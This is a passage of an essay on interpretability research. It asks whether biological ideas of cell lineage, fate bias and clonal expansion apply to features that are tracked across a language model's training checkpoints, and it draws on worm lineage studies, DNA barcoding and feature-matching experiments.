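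Finally, the researcher would train new dictionaries on every copy and check each for the latents that the carrier contains in the untouched copy. If the carrier seeds those latents, they should be missing more often from the copy without the carrier than from the two control copies. The untouched copy also needs a same-checkpoint control.

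## Can a feature have an ancestor in the way a cell does?

Stecher and colleagues write of lineages, seeds and descendants, as biologists do of cells. A cell has definite ancestors because every cell comes from an earlier one, so tracing the divisions back from any cell in an animal leads to the fertilised egg. McKenna and Gagnon (2019), in *Recording development with single cell dynamic lineage tracing*, define a lineage tree as a diagram of every cell's ancestry back to that egg. Wagner and Klein (2020), in *Lineage tracing meets single-cell omics*, use lineage to mean the history of divisions, including when a cell's ancestors and relatives were born, divided and died. Neither definition includes what the cells look like or do.

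### Watching every division

The classic lineage tree is that of *C. elegans*, a transparent worm about a millimetre long. To make it, Sulston, Schierenberg and colleagues watched living embryos under a microscope and sketched the nuclei, using colours to record depth (*The Embryonic Cell Lineage of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, 1983). Sulston spent 18 months on this, according to Dolgin's *C. elegans cell lineage, circa 1981*. The team saw each unique event at least twice, and wrote that the tree contained no guesses, so any mistakes would be clerical.

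Each cell's name records its ancestry, whereas a latent's number contains no information about its history. MSapa, for example, is the anterior daughter of MSap, which is the posterior daughter of MSa, which is the anterior daughter of MS.

The numbers in the tree also have to balance. One egg and 670 divisions give 671 cells, and 113 of these die on schedule in the hermaphrodite, leaving 558. A cell with no recorded parent would therefore mean that an observer had missed a division. If a feature has no match at the previous checkpoint, the matching may have failed, but the feature may also be new, so tracers can't be sure that they have missed a link.

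Close relatives in the worm often look different. Sulston and colleagues found three cases in the pharynx (the feeding organ) in which a neuron and a muscle cell are sisters. Identical muscle cells can also come from different branches of the lineage tree. Only the intestine and the germ line each arise from a single precursor that produces nothing else. Inferring ancestry from cell type would therefore get most of the tree wrong.

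Even this tree relies partly on resemblance. An observer can remember only a few cells at a time, so Sulston and colleagues often started partway through development, recognised cells by the arrangement of their neighbours, and followed them continuously from there. Recognising cells this way works because the arrangement hardly varies between embryos, and an observer who doubts an identification can start one division earlier.

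### DNA barcodes

Most animals have too many cells to watch, so biologists mark them. One method inserts a random DNA sequence, a barcode, into a cell's genome, and the cell copies it each time it divides. Researchers later sequence the cells, and those with the same barcode form a clone, the descendants of one marked cell. If cells acquire more barcodes as they divide, researchers can also work out the order of branching, because a barcode shared by twenty cells is older than one shared by only five of them.

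Suppose two precursor cells carry barcodes P and Q, and each produces one neuron and one muscle cell. Grouping the four by gene activity puts the two neurons together and the two muscle cells together, while grouping by barcode puts each neuron with its sister muscle cell. The barcode grouping matches the cells' ancestry because a barcode's sequence doesn't depend on what the cell became.

Barcode tracing can go wrong when two unrelated cells receive the same sequence by chance, or when sequencing misses a barcode. The first error is easy to estimate. TracerSeq, a method for zebrafish, uses barcodes of 20 DNA letters, which allows about a trillion sequences. Among 10,000 marked cells there are about 50 million pairs, so the expected number of accidental matches is about 0.00005. With 8 letters there are only 65,536 sequences, and 1,000 marked cells would produce about eight accidental matches.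 Giving each cell several barcodes solves the problem of accidental matches.

A lineage mark can distinguish cells that look alike but have different origins. The pharyngeal arches of a zebrafish embryo contain cells with similar gene activity, which look like one population. Wagner and Klein describe how TracerSeq barcodes divided them into cells from the neural crest and cells from another tissue, the lateral plate mesoderm. Only then could researchers identify genes active in the arch cells from the neural crest.

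### Matching features is closer to ordering cells by similarity

Biologists can also reconstruct development without marking cells. They measure gene activity in thousands of cells, link each cell to the ones most similar to it, and look for paths through the resulting network. A path from unspecialised cells to neurons suggests that the former develop into the latter. Wagner and Klein say researchers should treat such paths as hypotheses, and McKenna and Gagnon conclude that measurements of gene activity alone can't link static views of cells into a history.

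Feature matching takes the same steps with latents in place of cells, so it has the same weaknesses. Wagner and Klein call one of them state convergence, in which cells with different histories reach similar states. Suppose an attention head in layer 2 produces a feature for dates at step 1,000. By step 10,000 that head does something else, and a head in layer 3 produces a feature that fires on the same dates. Matching by firing pattern would report a single feature that persisted.

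Data on features are in some ways better than data on cells. Measuring a cell's gene activity usually destroys the cell, so each measurement comes from a different cell. Researchers tracing features can measure the same network repeatedly and know the order of the measurements. This makes the chain of features across checkpoints more plausible, but each link is still inferred from similarity.

A control could show how strongly a resemblance between features suggests that one descends from the other. In the *PolyPythias* suite, for example, a researcher could match the features of one run at step 10,000 with those at step 20,000 in the same run, and then with those at step 20,000 in a different run. No feature in the second run descends from any in the first, so any match between the runs is between features unrelated by descent.

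Suppose the match rate is 60 per cent between checkpoints of one run and 45 per cent between separate runs. The difference of 15 points depends on something specific to the first run. The other 45 points could come from persistence, or from any network of this kind learning such features from this text. A high match rate between runs would therefore show that a match on its own is weak evidence of persistence, though the features may still persist.

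### Is there anything that could serve as a mark?

*The development of single-cell lineage tracing technology and its application in immunotherapy* lists five common criteria for a lineage marker. It should not harm the cell, the cell's descendants should inherit it, and researchers should be able to detect it. It should also be specific in what it binds to, and give a consistent signal over time. The comparison with an unrelated run adds a useful test for networks, because a mark of ancestry should be absent where there is no ancestry. Four candidates do as follows:

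| Candidate | What it carries from one checkpoint to the next | Does it also link unrelated networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Latent number in a warm-started series | the dictionary's weights | yes |
| Shared code of a crosscoder | nothing, since one firing pattern is fitted to all checkpoints together | yes |
| The network's own weights | every weight, slightly changed | no |
| Later effects of an intervention | a difference between two copies of a run | no |

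A latent's number resembles a barcode in one respect, because it stays the same when the latent's meaning changes. But the number belongs to the dictionary, so if Xu and colleagues had replaced their next Pythia checkpoint with one from a different run, each latent would still have had a successor with the same number. In biology, it would be like a spot of ink on the microscope slide, which stays in place when one cell moves away and another takes its position.

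A crosscoder represents all the checkpoints with one shared code, but it doesn't pass anything from an early checkpoint to a later one. Its loss is a sum over checkpoints, so shuffling the 32 checkpoints before training would change neither the best possible loss nor the latents that achieve it. The shared code therefore shows that several versions of a network respond to the same tokens, but the researcher supplies the order of those versions. A crosscoder fitted to unrelated networks can also have shared latents, which can't indicate descent in that case.

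A network's weights persist through training. Each weight at step $t+1$ is its value at step $t$ plus a small update, so a later network descends from an earlier one. It is difficult to assign this descent to a single feature, because a feature in layer 6 depends on weights throughout the layers below, and those weights also produce thousands of other features. If inheriting a weight is enough for ancestry, every early feature is an ancestor of every later one.

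Some parts of a network keep their identity throughout training. An attention head has its own block of weights, so head 6 of layer 1 remains the same head even if its function changes. Each token also has its own row in the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, and the same row belongs to "century" at both step 0 and step 143,000, though its values may change. That row gives a first-layer feature for the single token "century" a label that doesn't depend on resemblance between checkpoints. Concepts such as "plural nouns for people" have no row of their own.

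Suppressing a feature for a while and then resuming training could show that a later feature depends on it. This evidence doesn't rely on resemblance, but it shows influence rather than descent, and a cell can influence cells that don't descend from it. In the worm *C. elegans*, the founder cell E produces only the intestine. Sulston and colleagues report that when James Priess removed E, the head did not take its normal shape, although no cell in the head descends from E.

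Biologists can trace cells by inserting a DNA barcode, which can be both harmless and heritable because a cell copies its DNA whether or not the barcode is useful. It is harder to mark a feature this way because gradient descent maintains or changes a weight according to its effect on the loss. A harmless mark has no such effect, so nothing in training would cause a new feature to inherit it. If the run uses weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, the mark also fades. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, a weight that receives no gradient keeps about 24 per cent of its value after 143,000 steps. Training would preserve a mark that lowered the loss, but such a mark would alter the development that the researcher wanted to observe.

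Biologists can sometimes trace cell lineages without inserting a mark. *Decoding cell fate*, a review of these methods, describes how researchers trace tumour samples using mutations that cells acquire naturally, though these mutations are rare, which limits the detail of the tree. A network's random starting weights are the nearest equivalent. Traces of them in a later network could show which run it came from, but again only for the network as a whole, not for individual features.

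### Where cells and features differ

Unlike a cell, which has one parent, a feature may have several or none. If an English latent and a Japanese latent merge into a bilingual one, both are equally its parents. Some cells in C. elegans also fuse, so that one cell contains nuclei from different branches of the lineage. Sulston and colleagues could still draw the lineage as a tree because they tracked nuclei, each of which has one parent. A merged feature has no comparable part to track.

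Cells also divide, which physically copies their contents. When a feature splits, training changes the network to treat two groups of contexts differently, without copying the feature, and the two groups may already have been distinguishable. A researcher can create extra latents by choosing a wider dictionary, whereas a biologist can't create extra cells by choosing a different microscope.

Finally, cells are separate objects. Late in the worm's development, a laser can kill one cell and leave its neighbours alive. Features share weights and often overlap in direction, so an intervention on one usually affects others. If we suppress everything along (1, 0) in the example of three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, the other two features each shrink from length 1 to 0.87. They also end up pointing in opposite directions, so they now cancel when both are present.

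The communities that Palla and colleagues followed in social networks are a better comparison for features than cells are. A community can gradually replace all its members, and its boundary depends on the method used to find it. Sociologists can trace the history of such a group without assuming that groups reproduce.

### What researchers mean by developmental words

Stecher and colleagues define their terms precisely, but several definitions differ a good deal from the biological ones:

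| Word | What they measure | What it means for cells |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | an active latent has no match at the previous checkpoint | a parent cell divides |
| Lineage | a latent has a match at each successive checkpoint | cells related through divisions |
| Descendant | a chain of overlapping firing patterns connects a latent to a persistent carrier | a cell produced by divisions of an earlier one |
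| Differentiation | a matched latent loses narrower latents that fired within its pattern and ends with none | a cell takes on a specialised type |

"Descendant" is the most misleading of these terms because Stecher and colleagues compute overlaps among latents at a single checkpoint, regardless of when each latent formed. A latent present since step 1,000 can therefore be called a "descendant" of a carrier that formed 39,000 steps later.

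"Life history" is a better term. It refers to what a single feature responds to, and how it influences predictions, over time. Stecher and colleagues also estimate how long features last, using Kaplan–Meier curves, a standard tool for studying patient survival in medicine. They find that broad and middling latents last about equally long. This analysis requires knowing when each feature appears and disappears, but it doesn't require any feature to be related to another.

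Their account of the first 1 per cent of training borrows from evolution instead. They suggest that the text acts as a selector, and that features that fire broadly survive because they receive gradient updates from more contexts. This kind of selection requires differences in survival but no reproduction, so it could operate on features that have no ancestors. Their explanation remains a proposal because their experiments don't measure the gradient each feature receives.

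*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) takes the comparison with embryos furthest, but applies it to tokens rather than features. The model is a small transformer with two layers and 16 attention heads. The "cells" are tokens in their contexts, and in place of gene activity each has 16 numbers called susceptibilities, one per head. A head's susceptibility for a token is negative if small changes to the head that make the model worse overall also tend to make that token harder to predict. Wang and colleagues interpret a negative number as a sign that the head helps predict the token, and a positive number as a sign that it hinders the prediction.

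Wang and colleagues then use UMAP, a method biologists often apply to gene activity. It flattens such lists into a picture, keeping similar items close together where possible. At the end of training the picture is long and thin, because a single direction accounts for about 95 per cent of the variance. They call this direction the head-to-tail axis, and the arrangement of token types along the shape its "body plan". Between steps 9,000 and 17,500 the shape thickens as the induction heads develop. A "spacing fin" also forms, made up of spaces that follow other spaces, with those after the longest runs mostly at its edge. They take the fin as a sign that the model learns to count spaces, though they have not worked out how it does so.

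The cells in Wang and colleagues' embryology are tokens, which don't divide, and the study doesn't trace descent. Each token can be reliably identified over training, however, because a token in a fixed piece of text is the same input at every checkpoint. When they write that spacing tokens migrate towards the tail, they mean that the network's treatment of those tokens changes. Four models trained from different starting weights also developed similar body plans without sharing an ancestor, although they used different heads for the same tasks.

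Wang and colleagues caution that UMAP can distort large distances, and Wagner and Klein give biologists the same warning about two-dimensional views. Wang and colleagues therefore checked the main changes against the original numbers. For example, the share of the induction tokens' variance along the second main direction rose from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent while the shape in the UMAP picture thickened.

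Other studies use terms that don't imply that one feature produces another. *Crosscoding Through Time* describes features for word endings as fading and grammatical features as emerging, referring to their effects on the model's answers, not to their presence. Xu and colleagues use "formation" for the process by which the activations of related tokens move closer together.

### Should researchers call it a lineage?

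The best argument for the word "ancestor" is that a training run is continuous. Each version of the network develops from the one before it, and a researcher could observe this almost as closely as Sulston observed embryos. Pythia-160M takes about 320 megabytes to store at two bytes per weight, so someone who trained a new copy could save every step from 1,000 to 2,000 in about 320 gigabytes. If a feature's firing pattern and direction changed only slightly at each step, it would be hard to argue that another feature had replaced it along the way.

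*Cell lineage tracing* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes computational methods that reconstruct lineages from data such as gene activity, alongside methods that mark cells. If inferring a history can count as lineage tracing for cells, it seems fair to apply the same standard to features.

That argument overlooks a difference in what is being estimated. A computed cell lineage estimates a tree of divisions that took place, and barcodes can show that the estimate is wrong. Features have no established parent-child relation for the method to estimate. Two researchers may agree on every activation and weight in the run and still disagree about whether the feature for "plural nouns" came from the one for "-ists", in which case they disagree about which rule to adopt for assigning ancestry.

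The continuity argument supports the narrower claim that *one* feature can persist. Most published feature lineages support only this claim, because one-to-one matching never produces a branch. They are more like the record of a single neuron through an animal's life than a family tree, so "feature history" would be a better name. The word "lineage" does little harm when it means a chain of matches and the paper gives the matching rule, but it can mislead readers into assuming that a broad early feature produced the narrower ones that overlap with it.

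The stronger claim that the later features in a branch developed from the earlier one would need a different kind of evidence. A researcher would have to show, with closely spaced checkpoints, that the later features separated from the earlier one without a gap, and that the same heads and neurons produce them. Suppressing the earlier feature during training should also disrupt the later ones. Even then, the later features would not be descendants in the biological sense, because nothing in the network had copied the earlier one.

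## Do fate bias and clonal expansion have counterparts in a network?

Biologists use fate bias to describe what a clone's cells tend to become, and clonal expansion to describe how many cells the clone produces. Features don't divide, so neither term applies to them literally. Either could still be worth keeping if it described something measurable in a network that plainer words, such as persistence, predictability and coverage, don't.

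### Fate bias in blood cells

A blood progenitor is an immature cell that can produce several types of mature blood cell. Its fate bias is its tendency to produce one type rather than another. Suppose progenitors of a certain kind produce neutrophils and monocytes, two types of white blood cell, equally often on average. If those with a particular pattern of gene activity produce neutrophils 80 per cent of the time, the pattern marks a bias towards neutrophils.

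Measuring a cell's gene activity destroys the cell, so nobody can measure a progenitor and then see what it becomes. Weinreb, Rodriguez-Fraticelli and colleagues (2020), in *Lineage tracing on transcriptional landscapes links state to fate during differentiation*, solved this with sister cells. They gave mouse progenitors barcodes that the cells copy into RNA, so sequencing a cell's RNA reveals both its gene activity and its clone. They sequenced some cells after two days in culture, when the cells had divided, and others on days 4 and 6, about 130,000 in total. The day 2 cells show a clone's early state, and their relatives from later days show what the clone became.

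Gene activity on day 2 only partly predicted fate. Sister cells grown in separate wells became the same types of cell more often than their measured gene activity could explain, so they had biases that RNA sequencing didn't detect. The missing information may be in their proteins, in how they pack their DNA, or in genes whose RNA is too scarce for the method to detect. Growing sisters apart also helps to separate a cell's own bias from the influence of its surroundings. Swift, Horns and Quake (2023) set out to quantify this distinction in *Lineage tracing reveals fate bias and transcriptional memory in human B cells*.

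A large clone can make the evidence for fate bias look stronger than it is. Suppose a clone contains 12 neutrophils and 3 monocytes. If each cell had chosen independently with even odds, at least 12 would be neutrophils about 1.8 per cent of the time. But all 12 neutrophils may descend from a single cell that committed early, in which case the clone reflects one or two decisions, not 15. A reliable estimate needs many clones that began in similar states. Denser lineage trees help to date the decisions. *Comprehensive Lineage Tracing Maps the Landscape of Cell Fate Decisions* (2026) reconstructs about three-quarters of the divisions in 16 mouse embryos, from more than 1.4 million cells, and measures when fates become restricted.

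### The chance that an early latent lasts

The closest counterpart to fate bias in a network is the probability that a feature present early in training will persist or take on a particular role. The only estimate for a language model comes from the classifier that Stecher and colleagues trained at step 1,000. Four of its 37 highest-ranked latents (10.8 per cent) were future carriers, compared with 1.2 per cent of all active latents. With only four successes, the 10.8 per cent figure is very uncertain, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about 4 to 25 per cent.

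If we treat 10.8 per cent as a fate bias, each of those 37 latents had roughly a one-in-nine chance of becoming a carrier. But the figure would be the same if four were certain to become carriers and the other 33 had no chance.

One training run can't separate these cases, because it shows only one outcome for each latent. A researcher would have to restart training many times from step 1,000, feeding in the remaining text in a different random order each time, and count how often each latent becomes a carrier. A latent that becomes a carrier in 18 of 20 runs has a strong bias, and one that does so in 2 has a weak bias. All the runs start from the same weights, so they can share one dictionary for step 1,000.

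The copies would correspond to sister cells and would allow the test for hidden biases that Weinreb and colleagues ran. Suppose the classifier gives each latent in a group an 11 per cent chance of becoming a carrier, and its six firing properties capture everything relevant. A latent from this group that becomes a carrier in one copy should then do so in another about 11 per cent of the time. If the figure is 70 per cent, something else in the network at step 1,000 affects the outcome, such as the latent's direction or how strongly later layers respond to it. Some agreement between copies could also come from the matching, so the same-checkpoint control is needed here too.

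Carrier status is also a fairly weak counterpart to cell fate. A biologist can recognise a neutrophil without knowing its history, but a carrier is defined by its long history, so the classifier predicts little more than survival. A closer counterpart would involve several roles that a researcher can identify from the final checkpoint alone. For example, a latent that responds to an idea in English might keep responding only to English, or it might come to respond to the same idea in Japanese too. Fate bias would then mean that some property of the latent at the earlier checkpoint predicts the outcome better than the overall frequency of each role and the latent's firing rate do.

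### A small network in which survival has a probability

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, ran a version of the repeated experiment on networks that learn modular addition. Given two numbers $a$ and $b$ below $p$, the network has to output the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $p$. Each number has its own embedding vector, and training arranges these vectors around circles. The circle of frequency $k$ places the number $n$ at the angle $2\pi kn/p$. With $p=59$ there are 29 possible circles. The random starting embedding contains a faint trace of all 29, but only three to five remain after training.

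The strength of a trace, which Ding and colleagues call its signal, is the squared length of a Fourier coefficient:

$$\mathbf F_k=\sum_{n=0}^{p-1}e^{-i2\pi kn/p}\,\mathbf E_n$$

Here $\mathbf E_n$ is the embedding vector of the number $n$. The signal is large if the vectors go through $k$ regular cycles as $n$ runs from 0 to $p-1$.

They took ten starting embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, changing the other starting weights and the training data every time. This gives each circle in each embedding a survival rate over 50 runs, which is the probability missing from the study of Pythia. The survival rate correlated with the circle's initial signal at 0.85. They also enlarged or shrank the signal of a single circle before training. A circle with a signal far above the average nearly always survived, and one far below it rarely did.

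This qualifies as a fate bias because a representation's probability of surviving depends on a measurable early state, and changing that state changes the probability. But a representation that starts weak can still survive. When Ding and colleagues set the signals of all but two frequencies to almost zero, the network sometimes developed a circle from one of the near-zero frequencies instead of the second strong one.

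They also used a classifier based on the signal and its early rate of change, which separated surviving circles from dead ones with 83.8 per cent accuracy. If 4 of 29 circles survive, predicting that every circle dies is right 86 per cent of the time, so the classifier's accuracy means little unless the two groups were of similar size.

Modular addition is an easy case because mathematics specifies the possible representations in advance. In a language model, a researcher would have to find the features with a dictionary and match them across runs, and both steps introduce errors. Still, the experiment shows that "fate bias" is a fair term for a network once repeated runs have provided a probability for an individual feature's outcome. Unlike "predictability", the term implies that the feature has a tendency before its outcome is settled and that the researcher's measurements may miss part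 of that tendency. For results from one run, such as the classifier's, "predictability" is more accurate.

### How clones expand

During an infection, the few T cells (a type of immune cell) whose receptors recognise the virus multiply. All the cells descended from one T cell, known as a clone, inherit its receptor sequence, which therefore works as a natural barcode. *Temporal dynamics of antigen-specific T cell expansion in primary SARS-CoV-2 infection* (Pyo, Chan and colleagues, 2026) used this barcode to follow about 500 expanding clones in ten deliberately infected volunteers. The clones typically doubled every 8 hours, so four days of growth would multiply a clone about 4,000-fold. They peaked on average 9.5 days after infection, at about 1 in 4,000 T cells, and then halved every two to three days.

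Clones can also expand slowly in a population whose total size hardly changes. Mitchell, Spencer Chapman and colleagues (*Clonal dynamics of haematopoiesis across the human lifespan*, 2022) sequenced 3,579 colonies, each grown from a single blood stem cell or progenitor, from ten people aged 0 to 81. They used shared mutations to work out which cells were related, and counted a clone as expanded if it made up more than 1 per cent of a person's colonies. The four adults under 65 had at most one expanded clone each, which accounted for less than 2 per cent of blood production. The four over 70 had 12 to 18 each, which together made up 32 to 61 per cent of each person's colonies. Most of these clones had begun to expand before the person was 40.

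A clone can grow large by chance, without being fitter. *Modeling T Cell Fate* describes a barcoding experiment in mice in which 5 per cent of the original cells produced the bulk of the immune response. In the simulations of *Stochastic Inheritance of Division and Death Times Determines the Size and Phenotype*, random differences in when cells divide and die were enough for about 10 per cent of cells to produce half the response. The median simulated family had about 1,000 cells and the largest about 100,000. A single clone can also take over a small group of stem cells by chance, a process called neutral drift.

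Researchers therefore test expansions against a null, a calculation of what chance would produce. Pyo and colleagues ran their detection procedure on data with the time points shuffled, and on the fluctuations between the day before infection and the day after, before any response had started. The estimated share of false detections was under 4 per cent in the first test and under 1 per cent in the second.

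In *Detecting and quantifying clonal selection in somatic stem cells*, Körber, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) separate selection from drift by using the harmless mutations that a clone's founder had already acquired. If the clone grows because of an advantage, these mutations all become common together, which leaves a visible shoulder in the distribution of mutation frequencies.

### What could expand in a network?

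A dictionary normally contains a feature once at each checkpoint, so there are no copies to count. The closest thing to a count is probably the number of attention heads that do the same job, such as the 12 of 128 heads that copied earlier text in Şahin and colleagues' ordinary model. But heads take up a job separately and do not divide. For a feature, "expansion" could mean that it fires on more tokens, contains more of the narrower features, or explains more of the variance in the activations.

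A latent firing on more tokens looks most like a clone growing. In a top-k dictionary, the total number of firings is fixed. For example, with 32 active latents on each of 20,000 tokens, there are 640,000 firings at every checkpoint, so if one latent gains firings, others must lose them. The total number of blood stem cells is also roughly constant. But the total for latents comes from a setting that the researcher chose and need not reflect any limit in the network.

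The dictionary's failure at layer 11 of Pythia-160M shows how misleading this can be. If active latents account for nearly all the firings, the average active latent fired on about 5 per cent of tokens at step 80,000 and 86 per cent at the end of training. This rise happened because the dictionary had stopped describing the layer, though it looks like a much greater expansion than any in old blood. The same-checkpoint control would correspond to Pyo and colleagues' comparison between two days without a response.

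Variance explained depends on how strongly a latent fires as well as how often. A latent that adds a vector of length 2 on 1 per cent of tokens has an average squared contribution of 0.04. If the length doubles, the contribution rises to 0.16, even though the latent fires on the same tokens. When latents' directions overlap, their separate contributions don't add up to the total, so a feature's "share" is poorly defined.

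Each principal direction of the activations has a well-defined share of the variance, which allows a mathematical comparison with clones. Mitchell and colleagues measure clonal diversity with the Shannon index, $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is each lineage's share of the sampled colonies. The effective rank that Stecher and colleagues compute is the exponential of the same expression, with shares of variance in place of shares of colonies. It fell steeply in layer 11, as clonal diversity does in old age. In both cases, a few lineages or directions account for more of the total. But a principal direction can combine many features, so the fall in effective rank doesn't show that any particular feature grew. "Concentration of variance" describes this change without suggesting that anything multiplied.

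### Why broad latents contain narrow ones by chance

Stecher and colleagues say that carriers "recruit" later features, and their evidence is containment. Of the three readings, this one sounds most like a growing clone, but it is also the easiest to produce by accident.

Suppose a broad latent fires on a share $b$ of all tokens, and an unrelated narrow latent fires on 100 tokens, each with a chance $b$ of also activating the broad one. If a researcher counts the narrow latent as contained when the overlap reaches 30 tokens, the probability of counting it by chance is

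$$P=\sum_{j=30}^{100}\binom{100}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{100-j}$$

For a dictionary with 2,000 such narrow latents, this gives:

| Share of tokens on which the broad latent fires | Probability of containing one unrelated latent | Expected number contained, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | less than 0.0001% | 0 |
| 20% | 1.1% | 22 |
| 25% | 15% | 299 |
| 30% | 54% | 1,075 |

A latent that goes from firing on 20 per cent of tokens to 30 per cent would therefore seem to gain more than 1,000 members, although it has no connection to any of them. Apparent expansion can simply be an exaggerated measure of the latent firing on more tokens.

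The standard correction for chance containment is to shuffle each narrow latent's firings across the sample, which preserves its firing rate but breaks its alignment with the broad latent. The researcher then recounts the contained latents, repeats the process many times, and accepts only the excess of the original count over the shuffled counts. Stecher and colleagues use 1,000 shuffles to judge changes in containment between checkpoints.

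Shuffling firings across the whole sample can underestimate the overlap expected by chance, because tokens on the same topic are grouped into passages. Suppose code makes up 10 per cent of a sample of 20,000 tokens. A broad latent fires on half of the code tokens and nowhere else, so it fires on 5 per cent of the sample. A narrow latent fires on 100 code tokens, chosen without regard to the broad one. They will overlap on about 50 tokens, but full shuffling predicts only 5, so the narrow latent looks like a special case of the broad one when the two only share a topic. Shuffling the firings within each passage predicts about 50, which removes the excess.

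This matters for the most striking resemblance between the two fields. In the three layers of Pythia-160M where the dictionaries kept working, the number of latents that contained at least ten others fell from 564 at step 1,000 to 254 at the end, while the scaffold's share of active latents doubled. So fewer broad latents came to cover more of the other latents, much as a few clones come to dominate the blood in old age.

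The shares mean different things, however. The expanded clones in Mitchell and colleagues' study are independent, so no colony belongs to two of them and their shares add up. A narrow latent can lie inside several carriers, so the scaffold's share can't be divided among them to show which grew. Stecher and colleagues also report that latents connected to a carrier fire on 4.4 times fewer tokens, on average, than unconnected ones, and associate this with growing specialisation. Chance would produce a difference in the same direction. If a broad latent fires on 20 per cent of tokens, a narrow latent with 100 firings has a 1.1 per cent chance of passing the cut-off in the example above by coincidence, and one with 1,000 firings has practically none.

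A network counterpart to clonal expansion would also have to help predict a feature's future growth. *The longitudinal dynamics and natural history of clonal haematopoiesis* reports that 92 per cent of blood clones grew at a steady exponential rate in older age, so their later size could be forecast. No one has shown that a latent's past growth in firing, containment or variance forecasts its future growth. Until someone does, "coverage" describes features as fully as "clonal expansion" does, without implying that they make copies.

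### Competition for limited capacity

Competition between clones may be the idea worth borrowing. In the model of Körber and colleagues, a selected clone grows by displacing other stem cells while the total number of stem cells stays constant. Pyo and colleagues' equation for T cells includes a competition term that lowers a clone's activation rate when other clones have more cells able to respond to the virus.

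A network might create similar pressure, because it has many features to represent in a limited number of dimensions. Ding and colleagues found some evidence of this in modular addition, where more circles survived when they gave each number a longer embedding vector. Fewer circles survived as they increased weight decay. With no weight decay, every circle survived and the network failed to generalise to sums it hadn't seen.

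They then modelled the signals $x_i$ of all the circles with linear equations:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\,x_j+b_i$$

If $\alpha_{ij}$ is negative for two different circles, a strong signal in circle $j$ goes with a decline in circle $i$, as competition would produce. A positive value suggests cooperation. Ding and colleagues found pairs of both kinds, and their equations reproduced the training curves well. Cooperation makes sense because the network could not solve the task with one circle, still had a high loss with two, and reached almost zero loss with three.

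The fitted coefficients describe the curves but don't prove that one circle displaced another. Weight decay shrinks every circle, so a weak one could disappear without any competition. A direct test would be to remove a strong circle from the starting embedding and see whether the weaker ones survive more often over repeated runs.

To test whether limited capacity pushes features out, a researcher could train several language models that differ only in layer width, on the same text in the same order. If it does, the wider models should keep more of the features they had at step 1,000, after allowing for matching failures at each width. Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M have similar numbers of carriers, but comparing them can't settle this because the larger model has twice as many layers as well as wider ones. If wider models did keep more features, it would be justified to say that features compete,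 without calling them clones.
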